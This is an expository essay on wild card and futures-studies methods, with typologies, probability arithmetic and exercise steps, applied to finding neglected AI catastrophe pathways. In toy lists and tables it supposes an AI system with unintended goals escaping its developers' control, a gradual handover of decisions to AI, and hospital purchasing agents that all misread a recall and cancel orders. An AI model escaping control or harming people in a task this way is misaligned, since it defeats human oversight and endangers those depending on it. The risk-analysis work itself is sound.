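# Wild card methods for finding neglected AI catastrophe scenarios

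## What is a wild card, and what would wider coverage of AI catastrophes mean?

A wild card is a possible future event that most people judge improbable but that would have a very large effect if it happened. The term is used in futures studies, which examines possible, plausible and preferable futures. It is borrowed from card games, where a joker turns up rarely and can change the outcome. Since the early 1990s, futurists have developed procedures for inventing wild cards, sorting them and working out their consequences.

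Wild card methods might help identify catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. Specialists who list the ways AI could cause a catastrophe can only list those they think of, and a danger nobody thinks of gets no research, monitoring or contingency plan. Whether wild card methods would find dangers that specialists miss is an empirical question, but answering it requires first defining what counts as a wild card and what counts as finding a new one.

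### From business planning to public policy

Three institutes published the first study of wild cards in 1992: BIPE Conseil in France, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies in Denmark and the Institute for the Future in the United States. They wrote for companies, and defined a wild card as a future development or event of fairly low probability with "a likely high impact on the conduct of business". Steinmüller (2004), in *Prognosen von gestern, Überraschungen von heute*, the opening of a German book on the subject, considers that definition a good starting point but incomplete. Low probability and large consequences are the criteria of ordinary risk analysis. Steinmüller thinks they miss why wild cards have such a strong effect, which is that they break the frame people use to make sense of events. The Three Mile Island reactor accident happened seven years before Chernobyl, but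 only Chernobyl changed how the wider public thought about nuclear power.

John Petersen of the Arlington Institute, an American futures organisation, extended the idea beyond business in his book *Out of the Blue* (1997). In KurzweilAI's *Wild Cards* (2001), an adaptation of the book, a wild card has to be global in scope, potentially disruptive, beyond the control of any single institution or person, and fast. The large-scale entry of women into the workforce in the 1950s surprised people and had great effects, but Petersen excludes it because societies had time to adjust. His criteria are so strict that he thought the last case was probably the crash of 1929 and the Depression after it. Steinmüller uses a looser standard and estimates that people have to rethink their picture of world affairs about once every ten years.

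Other futurists have been less strict about speed than Petersen. Hiltunen (2006), in *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, found that many of the examples in the literature were gradual changes. The speed condition affects which AI catastrophes an exercise can cover. Governments and companies might hand decisions to AI systems piece by piece until nobody can take them back. An exercise that adopts Petersen's conditions would exclude this catastrophe, but one that drops the speed condition could include it.

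Public bodies took up wild cards later than companies did. Smith and Dubois (2010), in *The ‘Wild Cards’ of European futures*, brought them into European spatial planning. They describe a practice developed furthest by firms trading in strategic commodities, partly to test how a large organisation reacts to an unforeseen shock. From 2008 to 2011 the European Commission funded iKNOW, which Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018), in *Surprising Scenarios*, call probably the first publicly funded international project devoted entirely to wild cards and weak signals. Bengston (2023), writing from inside the US Forest Service in *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*, complains that forest and environmental planners still mostly assume existing trends will continue. Companies have kept using wild cards. Creavis' *To Think Impossible Things* describes how the chemicals company Evonik used them to add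 unlikely but extreme risks to the ones it already tracked.

### Black swans, weak signals and unknown unknowns

The statistician Nassim Taleb calls a high-impact event that nobody concerned had considered beforehand a black swan. Hauptman and Steinmüller warn against confusing black swans with wild cards, which somebody has already imagined. Bengston instead treats black swans as the one class of wild card that no method can detect in advance. Hauptman and Steinmüller's narrower usage is better for judging methods, because on Bengston's usage every method for listing wild cards fails at part of its job by definition.

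The line between a wild card and a black swan depends on whose lists one checks. Steinmüller recalls that before 11 September 2001, superterrorism was mostly a fantasy of some American futurists and science fiction writers. Because they had already thought of the general idea, it counts as a wild card, but the attacks were as surprising as any black swan to people who had never come across it.

A weak signal is an early, ambiguous observation that may hint that a wild card is becoming more likely. The signal is evidence and the wild card is the event, though Hiltunen notes that people sometimes use the two terms as synonyms. Weak signals are difficult to use because someone has to interpret them. Hauptman and Steinmüller give the example of Nancy Kress's *Beggars* novels, in which a new kind of human being never sleeps. One reader could see an exaggerated version of today's trend towards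 shorter nights, another a forecast of human evolution, and a third a complaint about mental overload. The novels become a signal only after someone chooses a reading, and prejudice can easily determine that choice.

Hindsight makes this worse because, as Steinmüller observes, after a wild card has happened people notice the signals they had ignored and string them into a logical path leading to the event. Anyone who claims that scanning would have caught a past disaster already knows which signals mattered. *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation* (Mendonça, Cunha and colleagues, 2004) proposes scanning for the wild cards that an organisation can anticipate and training people to improvise for the rest.

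"The rest" includes unknown unknowns, the things people do not know that they do not know. No list can include these because, as Hauptman and Steinmüller argue, anything identified well enough to analyse is no longer unknown. At best, foresight can use what they call "proxies", invented near-unknowns that stand in for the real ones.

A wild card can probably help as a stand-in for a different event if the two have similar consequences. Imagine a power company that rehearses for a solar storm that knocks out the data centres running its AI dispatch system. The storm never comes, but a bad software update takes the system down one winter night, and the staff already know how to run the grid by hand. Practice at coping with an outage would be of little use if the system instead stayed up and fed the operators slightly false readings for a month. A wild card's value as a stand-in therefore depends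 on how closely its effects resemble those of the real surprise, which nobody can check beforehand.

### Unlikely one by one, likely together

Hauptman and Steinmüller argue that wild cards are worth studying even though any particular one will probably not happen. The number of possible wild cards grows the further ahead one looks, and so does the chance that at least one of them will occur. They credit this argument to Steinmüller and Steinmüller (2004), *Wenn das Unwahrscheinliche eintritt*, a book that includes a catalogue of 55 wild cards.

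Some arithmetic makes the argument easier to inspect. Take 60 wild cards, which is how many the iKNOW team picked out for detailed assessment, and give each a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years. Assume that they are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one makes no difference to the chances of the others. The chance that none happens is 0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 55%. The chance of at least one is the remainder:

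1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

The 1% is arbitrary, and Steinmüller explains why nobody can do much better. Estimating a probability requires a stable frame of reference and a record of past cases, and wild cards have neither. Steinmüller would bet against a German government privatising the motorways, but cannot say whether the odds over twenty years are one in ten or one in a hundred. Errors of that size greatly change the result. The chance of at least one of the 60 events happening is 6% if each has a 0.1% chance, and above 99% if each has a 10% chance. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect surprises from a long enough list of real possibilities, but a poor basis for any particular figure.

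Independence matters as much. The table keeps all 60 events at 1% and changes only how they hang together.

| How the 60 events are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45% | about 1 in 2 billion |
| Six independent groups of ten; each group happens whole or not at all | 6% | 6% |
| One cause behind all 60 | 1% | 1% |
| No two can both happen | 60% | 0 |

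Every row averages 0.6 events per decade. When events share causes, they cluster, so there are more quiet decades and the bad decades are much worse. A planner who looked only at the 45% would prepare for one shock at a time.

Petersen expected wild cards to cluster, with one setting off others. In his example, an environmental disaster causes an epidemic, countries go into quarantine, people stop flying, and the airline industry collapses. The effect on the probabilities depends on what the 1% measures. If it is each event's chance of starting on its own, the chance of at least one event stays at 45%, because something has to start the chain, but the expected number of events rises. If the 1% already includes cases where another event is the trigger, the chance of at least one falls below 45%. Petersen adds that two unrelated wild cards do more damage in quick succession than years apart,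 because the first has already exhausted the institutions that must deal with the second.

Bengston writes that people consistently underestimate the total number of wild cards, and cites psychological work on judgement under uncertainty. That may well be right, but the total depends on how a wild card is defined. Petersen's conditions yield perhaps one in the twentieth century, and Steinmüller's about one a decade. A high total also doesn't help anyone choose which wild cards to prepare for. Hauptman and Steinmüller concede that a creative team can invent far more than any organisation could prepare for, and that nobody can know in advance which ones will come.

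### Failure pathways and scenario coverage

Petersen's 2001 list of things that might trigger a wild card already included AI. The entry is one sentence about machines taking on more of the attributes of sentient beings. Because it mentions a technology without any description of how people would be harmed, nobody could use it to prevent anything.

A failure pathway fills that gap. It is a chain of causes that leads from the building or use of AI to serious harm. Scenario coverage is then the share of the failure pathways that matter which a given set of scenarios contains. Suppose, to keep things small, that only five pathways matter:

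1. Someone uses a model to design a pathogen and releases it.
2. An AI system with goals its developers did not intend gets out of their control.
3. Banks, hospitals and power grids come to depend on one model, and a single fault stops them all.
4. A military AI system mistakes an exercise for an attack, and its operators strike first.
5. Institutions hand over decisions bit by bit until they cannot take them back.

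One team writes twenty scenarios about an engineered influenza, an engineered smallpox and a wheat disease, varying the culprits and cities. All use the pathogen pathway, so the list covers only one of the five pathways. Another team writes just three scenarios, about a pathogen, a shared fault and a misread exercise, and covers three of the five. The first team's scenarios are variants of one cause, like the groups of ten in the table, so adding a twenty-first would barely change the chance that the list contains whatever actually happens.

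Two scenarios can be treated as variants of one if the same safeguard would stop both. For example, if a company that synthesises DNA to order would block both the influenza and the smallpox by screening its customers, the two scenarios count once. This test is rough because the coverage score depends on how finely the pathways are divided. Splitting the pathogen pathway into attacks by states and attacks by individuals would raise the first team's coverage from a fifth to a third (assuming its culprits include both), even though nobody has written a new scenario. There is also no complete list of pathways outside a toy example like this one, so any measurement of coverage has to borrow a reference list and can only compare one set of scenarios with another.

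### Better at what, and for whom?

The natural alternative to a wild card method is expert brainstorming, in which specialists list possibilities together without prescribed categories, prompts or steps. A structured method prescribes at least one of those. The two approaches overlap, because wild card exercises also rely on experts working together, and Hauptman and Steinmüller say that imagination "springs up in team brainstorming" before individuals deepen it. A fair comparison would use the same people for the same number of hours and change only the structure.

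Hauptman and Steinmüller do have a reason to expect structure to help. In Delphi surveys, where experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers in between, organisers often set aside opinions far from the mainstream, and those opinions may be the hints one needs. But this is an objection to methods that seek consensus, which a free brainstorm need not do, so applying it to brainstorming would require further evidence.

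"Better" could also mean more entries, more distinct pathways, or entries that officials act on, and achieving one does not guarantee the others. The experts in iKNOW rated policymakers' preparedness as very low even for wild cards they rated very important, and a wider list would not by itself improve preparedness. The notice *preparing for the unpredictable* summarizes Karlheinz Steinmüller's argument, from an essay for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, that policymakers will use wild cards seriously only when they get the chance to play with them. If he is right, an exercise could be worth running for its participants even if it found no new pathway.

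How surprising an event is depends on the audience. In Steinmüller's example, a working cold fusion reactor would astonish most physicists, while the average citizen would see a promising new source of energy. Bengston notes that a wild card can have high credibility with experts and low credibility with everyone else, and the futurist Oliver Markley built a typology on this difference. In AI, people who study loss of control may have considered the second pathway for years and given little thought to the third, while the opposite may be true of a banking regulator. If an exercise persuades the regulator to take the second pathway seriously, the regulator has learned about a scenario they had neglected, but the field has learned nothing new. It is much harder to find a pathway that none of the researchers had written down, and a claim to have done so needs better evidence.

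## What kinds of wild card are there, and which blind spot does each typology address?

Many writers still define wild cards only by their high impact and low probability. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) does this and treats "black swan" as a synonym. With only those two criteria, a team cannot distinguish dangers that people have never heard of from dangers they have heard of and dismissed. Futurists who build typologies add another criterion, which usually reflects the kind of blind spot that worries them.

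### Credibility as a third criterion

Oliver Markley, an emeritus professor at the University of Houston-Clear Lake, worried about warnings that experts accept and hardly anyone else does. In *A New Methodology for Anticipating STEEP Surprises* (2011) he added credibility to probability and impact. (STEEP is a futurists' acronym for the social, technological, economic, environmental and political domains.) This gave him four types, which the foresight company Shaping Tomorrow has taken into its own guide to analysing surprises:

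- Type I: low probability, high impact, high credibility. Few people dispute that the event could happen, but it is unlikely.
- Type II: high probability, high impact, low credibility. Experts expect the event, and most other people do not take it seriously.
- Type III: high probability, high impact, disputed credibility. Experts expect it, and other people are arguing about it.
- Type IV: high probability, high impact, high credibility. Experts expect it and the public agrees with them.

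All the types are high-impact, so they differ only on the other two criteria. Type IV isn't a wild card in the usual sense, because hardly anyone thinks the event improbable.

According to Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, Type II came from Markley's look back at past wild cards. Markley found a point at which experts were persuaded but the mainstream was still unaware or unconvinced, and he gave global warming as an example. In a simplified history, global warming passes through all four types. It was Type I while scientists thought severe warming possible but unlikely. It became Type II as evidence accumulated and scientists raised their estimates, while the public took little notice. It reached Type III when newspapers and parliaments began to argue about it, and it becomes Type IV wherever the public comes to accept the scientists' view. Only the move from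 Type I to Type II requires experts to learn anything about the climate, because the later moves depend on other people changing their minds.

In the first move, credibility drops from high to low even if nobody in the audience has changed their mind. Someone who thinks an event is possible but unlikely agrees with the experts as long as the experts think so too. Once the experts decide that the event is likely, the same opinion counts as disbelief. Credibility in Markley's scheme therefore makes most sense as the audience's willingness to accept the experts' current estimate.

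Markley names four of the six possible combinations of two probability levels and three credibility levels. He has no type for an event that experts think improbable and the audience either disputes or finds absurd. This gap matters when looking for neglected AI catastrophes, because a pathway that everybody dismisses is more neglected than one that experts already expect. Type II doesn't help find such a pathway, because it includes an event only after experts have recognised the danger.

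### Why a likely event stays incredible

Markley also listed ways a warning can fail to persuade. Hines says there are six sources of resistance but lists seven. The mildest is passive disbelief, where the audience has no opposing view but lacks the information. In discounting, people have the information and ignore it. In active disbelief, they declare the event impossible because it contradicts something else they hold dear. Disinformation means that propaganda has disguised the facts, and censorship means that the authorities have suppressed them. Under a taboo, anyone who publicly calls the event credible loses their standing. Disrepute means that the messenger's bad reputation prevents a fair hearing.

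Each of these calls for a different response, and a briefing paper helps only with the first. For example, an engineer at a company that sells one AI model to most of a country's hospitals might think a single fault could stop them all, but not say so at a workshop in front of those customers. The organisers would then conclude that nobody in the industry took the idea seriously. An anonymous questionnaire might have revealed the engineer's concern, but giving the hospitals more information would not have made the engineer speak up.

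Some warnings fail even though the audience believes them. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) point out that decision makers can be surprised despite a warning because it came too early or because they had more immediate threats to deal with. This happened with the many warnings of a pandemic before COVID-19. A Type IV danger, which everyone accepts, can therefore still catch a government unprepared.

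Promoters of bad ideas can also use Markley's list as an excuse, as cold fusion shows. In a 2011 talk at a workshop in Moscow, Victor van Rij of the Netherlands Council for Science and Technology gave cheap, clean fusion at low temperatures as an example of a wild card that policymakers should be watching (van Rij, 2011, *Use of Horizon scanning and wild cards in Foresight*). He wrote in his slides that after Fleischmann and Pons's failed announcement nobody would risk a career on repeating the experiments, so the subject became almost forbidden. He then listed renewed interest from the US military and NASA, encouragement from a Nobel laureate, and an Italian inventor's demonstration of a one-megawatt reactor that October. He predicted that clean fusion would be available within the coming decade.

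The decade passed without a cold fusion breakthrough. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that cold fusion would have been revolutionary if it had worked, and report a scientific consensus that it mainly showed the perils of bypassing peer review. The idea was taboo, disreputable and actively disbelieved, and the disbelievers were right. Low credibility is therefore no evidence that an event is likely, so an organiser who puts an event in Type II needs separate grounds for rating its probability as high. Van Rij advised asking who is sending a signal and why.

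Markley himself stretches the type in *Aspirational guidance for wiser futures* (2015), which applies "Type II" thinking to an epochal transformation of human culture set off by a global crisis. The article's summary describes Type II thinking as highly credible to knowledgeable experts, yet Markley concedes that the results include "fringe" thinking. Both descriptions can be true only if the person who proposes an idea can decide who counts as knowledgeable.

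### Sudden shocks and slow breaks

Hiltunen was concerned with a different blind spot, the failure to notice something that has been going on for years. She found that many published wild cards were really gradual changes. She sorted the examples by speed and kept the name "wild card" for the fast ones. Bengston notes that her definition did not require low probability, so an event that experts thought quite likely could still qualify if it unfolded rapidly.

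Hines agrees that gradual changes are not wild cards, and adopts Hiltunen's point that people may be surprised only because they weren't paying attention. He has since proposed that a real wild card must be sudden, meaning that it leaves no useful time for planning. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 might fail this test, because the US government had considered the possibility and there were warning signs among the irrelevant information. He suspects that few published wild cards would pass.

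Excluding gradual changes makes the vocabulary tidier, but a team that does so has to keep a second list for them, or nobody will track them. Petersen's Arlington Impact Index, a score with seven components, avoids this problem by rating speed on a scale from days to decades. Van Rij avoids it by counting "tension building" as a kind of wild card, in which an almost invisible trend or sequence of events ends in an upheaval such as the Arab Spring. His other kinds are sudden events with historical precedent, such as large earthquakes; sudden events that people can imagine but that may never occur, such as the arrival of aliens; and the unimaginable. With this broad definition, van Rij estimates that a worldwide wild card occurs every two to three years.

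Philip van Notten and two colleagues class both fast and slow changes as discontinuities. An abrupt discontinuity is a shock, while a gradual one is a long process that ends somewhere quite different from where it began, though no single step looks like a break. Suppose a lender's staff overrule its AI system in one case out of five, then a few years later in one out of fifty, and finally never. Nobody could name the day the staff stopped making the decisions. The remedy is to record a chosen quantity from the start, in this case the rate at which staff overrule the system.

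Van Notten, whose dissertation on scenario-building appeared as *Writing on the Wall* (2005), examined 22 scenario studies with Sleegers and van Asselt. Half considered discontinuities, abrupt or gradual. Bengston reports that ten of those eleven used an intuitive process, with group sessions and qualitative information. The studies that left discontinuities out used more formal processes, relying on experts, quantitative data and computer models.

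The split is too lopsided to be an accident of a small sample, but it doesn't show that workshops make people think of discontinuities. A team that already wants to explore surprises may well choose a workshop, while one that wants to forecast timber prices will build a model. It also doesn't show that structured methods work better than expert brainstorming. A group session can be either, and the "formal" studies were formal in their data and modelling, which is different from giving a group categories and prompts. If anything, the result is a reason not to assume that more procedure produces more surprises.

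### Did anyone mean it to happen?

Hauptman and Steinmüller divide wild cards by origin into planned and unplanned events. A technological breakthrough from a research programme is planned, though it often has unplanned consequences, while a natural disaster is unplanned. Bengston adds unanticipated consequences as a separate origin. Van Rij divides events into natural and human ones, then divides the human ones into intentional events, such as a terrorist attack, and unintentional ones, such as an industrial accident or the fall of the Berlin Wall.

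Distinguishing planned events from accidents corrects the habit of imagining only one sort of cause, which comes from jobs that focus on enemies, as security officials' do, or on faults, as safety engineers' do. The distinction also helps a team decide where to look for information. Somebody already knows about a planned event, so it surprises only people outside the plan, whereas an accident has no such insider.

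The European Union's FESTOS project, which Hauptman and Steinmüller describe, shows the limits of building wild cards from one origin. Its scan of emerging technologies found three broad categories of threat: the disruption of certain applications, wider access to technologies once confined to the military or specialist laboratories, and surprising malicious uses of things developed for good purposes. The team built its scenarios on the malicious uses, which was sensible for a security project. In one scenario, a hostile signal makes everyday objects fall to pieces. But such an exercise has no obvious way to include a catastrophe in which nobody means any harm.

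The simple split between planned and unplanned events doesn't work for AI, because companies build the systems on purpose and so every pathway begins with a planned event. The distinction is useful only if one asks whether anyone intended the harm, rather than the technology.

Langan Riekhof and Lin offer a finer division, by stages in the life of a technology. Decision makers can be surprised by a scientific breakthrough or by its timing, as when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, at least five years before American intelligence expected one. They can be surprised by a new use, such as hobby drones that drop grenades, or by how fast people adopt something. They can also be surprised by a secondary effect that appears long afterwards in a different sector from the one the product served, as with asbestos. The last category is the cascade, in which several technologies or social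 changes combine. Langan Riekhof and Lin think the greatest risk now may be failing to anticipate unplanned uses and long-term disruption, more than failing to forecast particular inventions. Their typology addresses a common blind spot among people who follow technology, who watch for new breakthroughs and pay less attention to how people are using existing ones.

### How much warning was there?

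Bengston sorts wild cards by whether anyone could detect them in advance, because that determines how an organisation should respond. Wild cards "in plain sight" resemble past events or are preceded by clear early signals. Experts know they are coming, even if they can't say when. His main example is COVID-19. He also includes Markley's Type II wild cards and what the policy analyst Michele Wucker calls gray rhinos, which are large, obvious threats that people ignore. The right response is to identify and monitor these wild cards and convince decision makers that they are real.

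Wild cards "on the horizon" give faint signals or none, but someone might still think of them by combining imagination, method, specialist knowledge and luck. Bengston recommends techniques that draw on creativity. One of his examples is a short-story competition that a committee of the Finnish parliament ran, which attracted 132 entries about future surprises.

"Over the horizon" is Bengston's name for black swans. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, similarly argues that a surprise can go far beyond what people could have conceived from what they knew beforehand, even when it is about as extreme as past events. Researchers have tried to find black swans by simulation. For example, Ilmola and Rovenskaya applied extreme shocks to a model of many interacting agents, and in one run whole regional economies collapsed. But the modellers had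 supplied the data and the rules of behaviour, so Bengston concludes that such models are better suited to his first two classes of wild card. For black swans he recommends general resilience, which includes keeping a system's parts loosely connected so that some keep working when others fail.

Bengston is concerned that organisations overlook a mismatch between the danger and their response. An organisation with an excellent monitoring system may think it is well protected, but monitoring is of little use against events that have no warning signs.

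Any advantage of wild card methods over expert brainstorming would have to come from Bengston's middle class, the dangers on the horizon, because experts already know about those in plain sight and no method can find those over the horizon. A better way of searching could be very valuable if many of the missing AI pathways are on the horizon, but if few are, it will mostly produce variants of what people have already written down. The typology makes this question clearer but can't tell us how many there are, because nobody can count pathways that are still unknown.

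Pearl Harbor, his example of an event on the horizon, also shows that the classes are unstable. In 1940 Matthew Ridgway, later a general, wrote a war game about a surprise attack on the American fleet there. His fellow officers refused to play it, calling it a "possibility so improbable that it did not constitute a proper basis for maneuver". They had been told about the scenario, so their failure looks more like Markley's active disbelief than a lack of imagination.

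### Four AI pathways under each scheme

Four AI pathways from the earlier toy list are useful to compare: the designed pathogen, the shared fault (a sudden accident), loss of control, and the slow handover of decisions, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

Sorting the pathways by Markley's scheme requires opinions about them. Suppose a panel of AI safety researchers rates the last two pathways as likely and the first two as unlikely. Suppose also that the audience is a group of finance ministry officials, who readily accept that a pathogen attack or a shared fault could happen, disagree with one another about loss of control, and find the slow handover absurd. The other rows are rough judgements, and a reader may reasonably move some of them.

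| Criterion | Pathogen | Shared fault | Loss of control | Slow handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and credibility (Markley) | Type I | Type I | Type III | Type II |
| Speed (Hiltunen) | Wild card | Wild card | Wild card if fast | Gradual change |
| Kind of break (van Notten and colleagues) | Abrupt | Abrupt | Either | Gradual |
| Intention behind the harm | Intended | Unintended | Not intended by any person | Unintended |
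| Advance warning | In plain sight | In plain sight | In plain sight | In plain sight |
| Stage of the technology | New use | Adoption | Timing of a breakthrough | Long-term effect |

Hiltunen's criterion is the only one that excludes a pathway, the slow handover. The warning row has the opposite fault of putting all four pathways in the same class. Attacks with pathogens and large software failures have happened before, and researchers have been warning about the other two much as epidemiologists warned about a pandemic. A team using only Bengston's classes would have no reason to notice if its list contained ten outages and no slow handover.

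Sorting by intention separates the pathogen well enough, but it groups the shared fault with the slow handover, though their safeguards have little in common. A backup system would help with the shared fault but not with the handover. The division by stages gives each pathway its own place, so it is the best of the six for spotting a gap in this particular list. But it puts loss of control under the timing of a breakthrough, which covers a powerful system arriving earlier than expected and leaves out what the system then does.

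All these schemes sort single events, but a failure pathway is a chain of events. The shared fault counts as sudden because the outage is sudden, but hospitals and banks may have spent ten years coming to depend on the same model, and those years are when somebody could have prevented the outage. The attacker intends the pathogen release, but the company that built the model does not. A team could get more from these typologies by applying them to each step in the chain. For the shared fault, it would then find the slow, unintended growth in dependence that the label "sudden accident" leaves out.

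It is uncertain whether these typologies improve the lists that people produce, because the case for each rests on examples and argument, as does much of the field. Bruno Silva's thesis *Wild Cards: Surveying Extreme Change* (2013) found 71 relevant articles, 65% of them theoretical.

### Improbable to whom?

The placings in the first row of the table depended entirely on who was in the room, so they can change without anything happening in the world. Three of the four change if the ministry stays the same but the safety researchers are replaced with bank supervisors, who think a shared fault likely and the other three pathways unlikely. The pathogen stays in Type I. The shared fault moves to Type IV, because the supervisors expect it and the officials already accepted it. Loss of control becomes improbable and disputed, and the slow handover becomes improbable and incredible. Both drop out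 of the scheme, because Markley has no type for either combination.

The composition of a single panel can have the same effect. Suppose five researchers put the chance of some event at 60% and five put it at 2%. The average is 31%, so if the organiser counts anything above one in three as "high probability", the event is classed as improbable. If two more people from the first camp join, the average rises to 36% and the event is classed as probable. Both averages hide the thirtyfold disagreement between the experts, which is what an outsider would most want to know about.

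Speed is a somewhat more objective criterion, since people can usually agree on whether something took a day or a decade. But Hiltunen cared about speed because of its link to surprise, which varies from person to person. Petersen wrote that wild cards generally surprise everyone, but Hines doubts that any wild card surprises literally everyone.

Langan Riekhof and Lin offer a partial solution. Their definition requires a strategic surprise to surprise a particular decision maker, one responsible for the policy in question. A team that follows it has to name whose expectations it means, so others can check the claim by asking that person or reading what they published. The same rule would help with probability and credibility if the team recorded each group's answers separately instead of dividing the world into experts and everyone else. It would then see that one group considers the slow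 handover likely, another unlikely and a third absurd. When someone claims to have found a new AI pathway, the relevant party is the research field, whose published lists show what its researchers had already considered.

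## How is a wild card exercise carried out?

Most wild card exercises follow roughly the same steps. The organisers write down their current assumptions, collect candidate events, merge the duplicates, choose a few to study, score them, trace their consequences and decide which early signs to watch. Each step builds on the one before, so organisers rarely return to an event they dropped early.

In an invented example, thirty hospitals in one region use AI agents to order medicines, and the hospitals' planners want to know how this could go badly wrong.

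### Stating the assumptions

The planners start by listing the assumptions in documents they already rely on, such as forecasts, budgets and contingency plans. Under their contingency plan, a hospital that runs short of a medicine borrows from the others, which works only if the hospitals don't all run short at once. Now that AI agents place the orders, the plan also depends on an unwritten assumption that the hospitals' agents won't all make the same mistake on the same day.

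Negating that assumption produces a wild card. The hospitals bought their agents from different vendors, but those vendors all used the same underlying model, and so did the vendors that supply hundreds of other hospitals across the continent. A regulator recalls one batch of a common antibiotic, and every agent misreads the notice as covering the whole drug. By noon the agents have cancelled all their orders for it and told the pharmacies to lock up their stock.

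This step fails when the assumptions are too vague. Negating "AI will make purchasing more efficient", for example, gives only less efficient purchasing, which isn't an event. The step also fails when people leave out assumptions that seem too obvious to mention. Shaping Tomorrow's guide advises teams to look for "universally accepted paradigms that could break", but places this after they have listed and classified their surprises, so the list consists of ideas people had when they arrived.

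### Where candidates come from

Candidates can come from interviews as well as from negated assumptions. For RACE2050, an EU project on the future of European transport, Hauptman, Hoppe and Raban combined interviews and brainstorming sessions with a search of publications (*Wild cards in transport*, 2015). Their experts kept suggesting driverless cars, which the team thought were hardly wild any more, so it added a ban on cars with human drivers. The team acknowledged that the experts' imagination limited how wild its list could be.

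Interviewers can find more experts by asking each one to recommend others, as Markley suggests. This "snowball" method reaches people the organisers have never heard of, though experts may well recommend people who think as they do.

Horizon scanning depends less on who knows whom. The *Final Report Summary* for iKNOW, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes four scanning strategies. The team searched both inside and outside EU-funded research, using its own scanners and volunteers for each. Its scanners went through more than 3,000 EU-funded projects, while the outside sources included blogs, news, journal articles and official reports. Scanning on this scale produces a lot of material, but research projects mostly describe what their researchers hope to achieve. A scanner would be unlikely to find the hospitals' problem there, because nobody intends thirty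 purchasing agents to misread a recall.

A team can also combine trends. The hospitals are handing over more of their ordering to agents, and vendors are settling on a small number of models. Each trend is familiar, but the danger is apparent only when they are considered together. Forty trends make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so a team has to guess which combinations deserve an hour of discussion.

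Experts who disagree with their colleagues are another source of ideas, but average ratings tend to hide their views. In *Facing the future*, Könnölä, Salo and colleagues describe an exercise that the European Commission's policy advisers commissioned in 2009. Some 270 experts rated 381 issues, and the organisers ranked the issues by how far the ratings diverged as well as by their average. A wide spread may only mean that the wording was unclear and people rated different things, so somebody still has to ask the outliers what they were thinking of.

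Science fiction is another source of wild cards. The iKNOW team searched novels for them and invited writers to its workshops. Hauptman and Steinmüller report that the results were about as good as those from other sources. They argue that novelists often understand people and technology better than some futurists do, because a story needs characters with everyday habits and somebody who abuses the invention. But novelists choose the most dramatic outcome over the most plausible one. Asked to write about the hospitals' agents, a novelist might well invent a malevolent machine, when the actual danger is a large number of agents that are all trying to follow the rules.

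### Merging and choosing

This searching produces a long list with many repetitions. The hospital planners have one candidate in which the agents cancel their antibiotic orders and another in which they cancel their insulin orders. These are variants of the same error, so the planners merge them. They also have a candidate in which the shared model goes offline and the agents stop working.

The outage should stay separate under the earlier test of whether one safeguard would stop both events. Paper order forms would help in an outage, but nobody would use them after the misread recall, because every screen would look normal.

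Merging fails when a team also groups candidates that only share a theme. In the 2009 exercise, participants had to combine at least three issues from at least two policy areas into a "cross-cutting challenge". One such challenge, about saving water and food to prevent conflict, included a major war by 2020, attacks on infrastructure and the worldwide spread of surveillance sensors. The workshop ended with three overarching challenges, about natural resources, social change and better governance. Könnölä and colleagues admit that clusters can be more abstract than the issues in them and hard to interpret. They recommend recording which issues went into each cluster, so that readers can still find specific issues such as the war.

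Selection eliminates more wild cards than merging does. iKNOW collected more than a thousand wild cards and weak signals and analysed 120, about 10% of the total according to *ERA Toolkit* (Ravetz, Miles and Popper, 2011). RACE2050 kept only 14 wild cards. Hauptman and colleagues tried to include technological, geopolitical and social events, as well as some that pointed in opposite directions, such as very fast transport and a widespread move to slow living.

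iKNOW's selection method is a problem for anyone looking for neglected dangers. According to Hauptman and Steinmüller, the team selected its 120 items in the context of the EU's "Grand Challenges", a list of problems that officials already recognised. A candidate that fits no recognised problem may be the most valuable one, but it is also the easiest to drop. There is still a good argument for this method, because Könnölä and colleagues cite another scanning exercise whose organisers found that links to issues policymakers were already aware of made the results more useful. As a compromise, a team could reserve a few places for candidates that fit nowhere. The hospital planners might use one of these places for the misread recall, since their other AI candidates all involve agents that break down or are attacked.

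### Questions for the experts

The shortlist next goes to experts, who give each event a set of scores. The questions matter a great deal here. Myllylä, Sajeva and colleagues (2011), in *iKnow Delphi 2.0 / National Survey*, the report on Finland's part in iKNOW, reproduce the ones the project used. Experts rated each wild card on five-point scales for:

- its originality, from "fairly well known" to "too wild";
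- the priority policymakers should give it in the short and longer term, considering its likelihood;
- its importance for science and innovation policy, both in the expert's country and in the EU;
- its potential impact on eight domains, which were physical infrastructure, virtual infrastructure, social welfare, the economy, security, governance, the environment, and science and innovation;
- how well prepared decision makers were.

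They also picked the two research strategies most likely to improve preparedness, and suggested signals that the event might be on its way.

The question about priority mixes likelihood with severity. An expert could reasonably answer "critical" for an event they thought almost impossible but disastrous, or for one they thought almost certain. Myllylä and colleagues nevertheless report the answers as likelihoods. The time horizons are also unclear. The short term is less than five years in the Finnish report, less than ten in Hauptman and Steinmüller's account, and the period up to 2020 in CORDIS.

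Myllylä and colleagues acknowledge that the survey, despite its name, was not a Delphi in the usual sense, because respondents couldn't see one another's answers or revise their own. Only 2 to 16 people in Finland rated the national importance of each of the ten wild cards chosen for that country. Two people rated a disease that destroys the world's algae fuel. Their average was 2.5 with a standard deviation of 2.12, so one must have answered 1 (no importance) and the other 4 (high importance). Neither thought the event was of moderate importance, but the report classes it as "moderate".

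RACE2050 had a better design. It drew 281 experts, with 42 to 69 responses for each wild card, and it asked about likelihood separately from importance. Experts gave a likelihood for each of five periods, from the present until after 2050, so the same event can be a wild card in one period and a likely event in another, as Hauptman and colleagues point out. The experts then judged whether each transport industry would gain or lose and by how much, how soon the full impact would arrive, how wide an area it would affect, how vulnerable each industry was, how important it was to prepare, and what the early signs might be.

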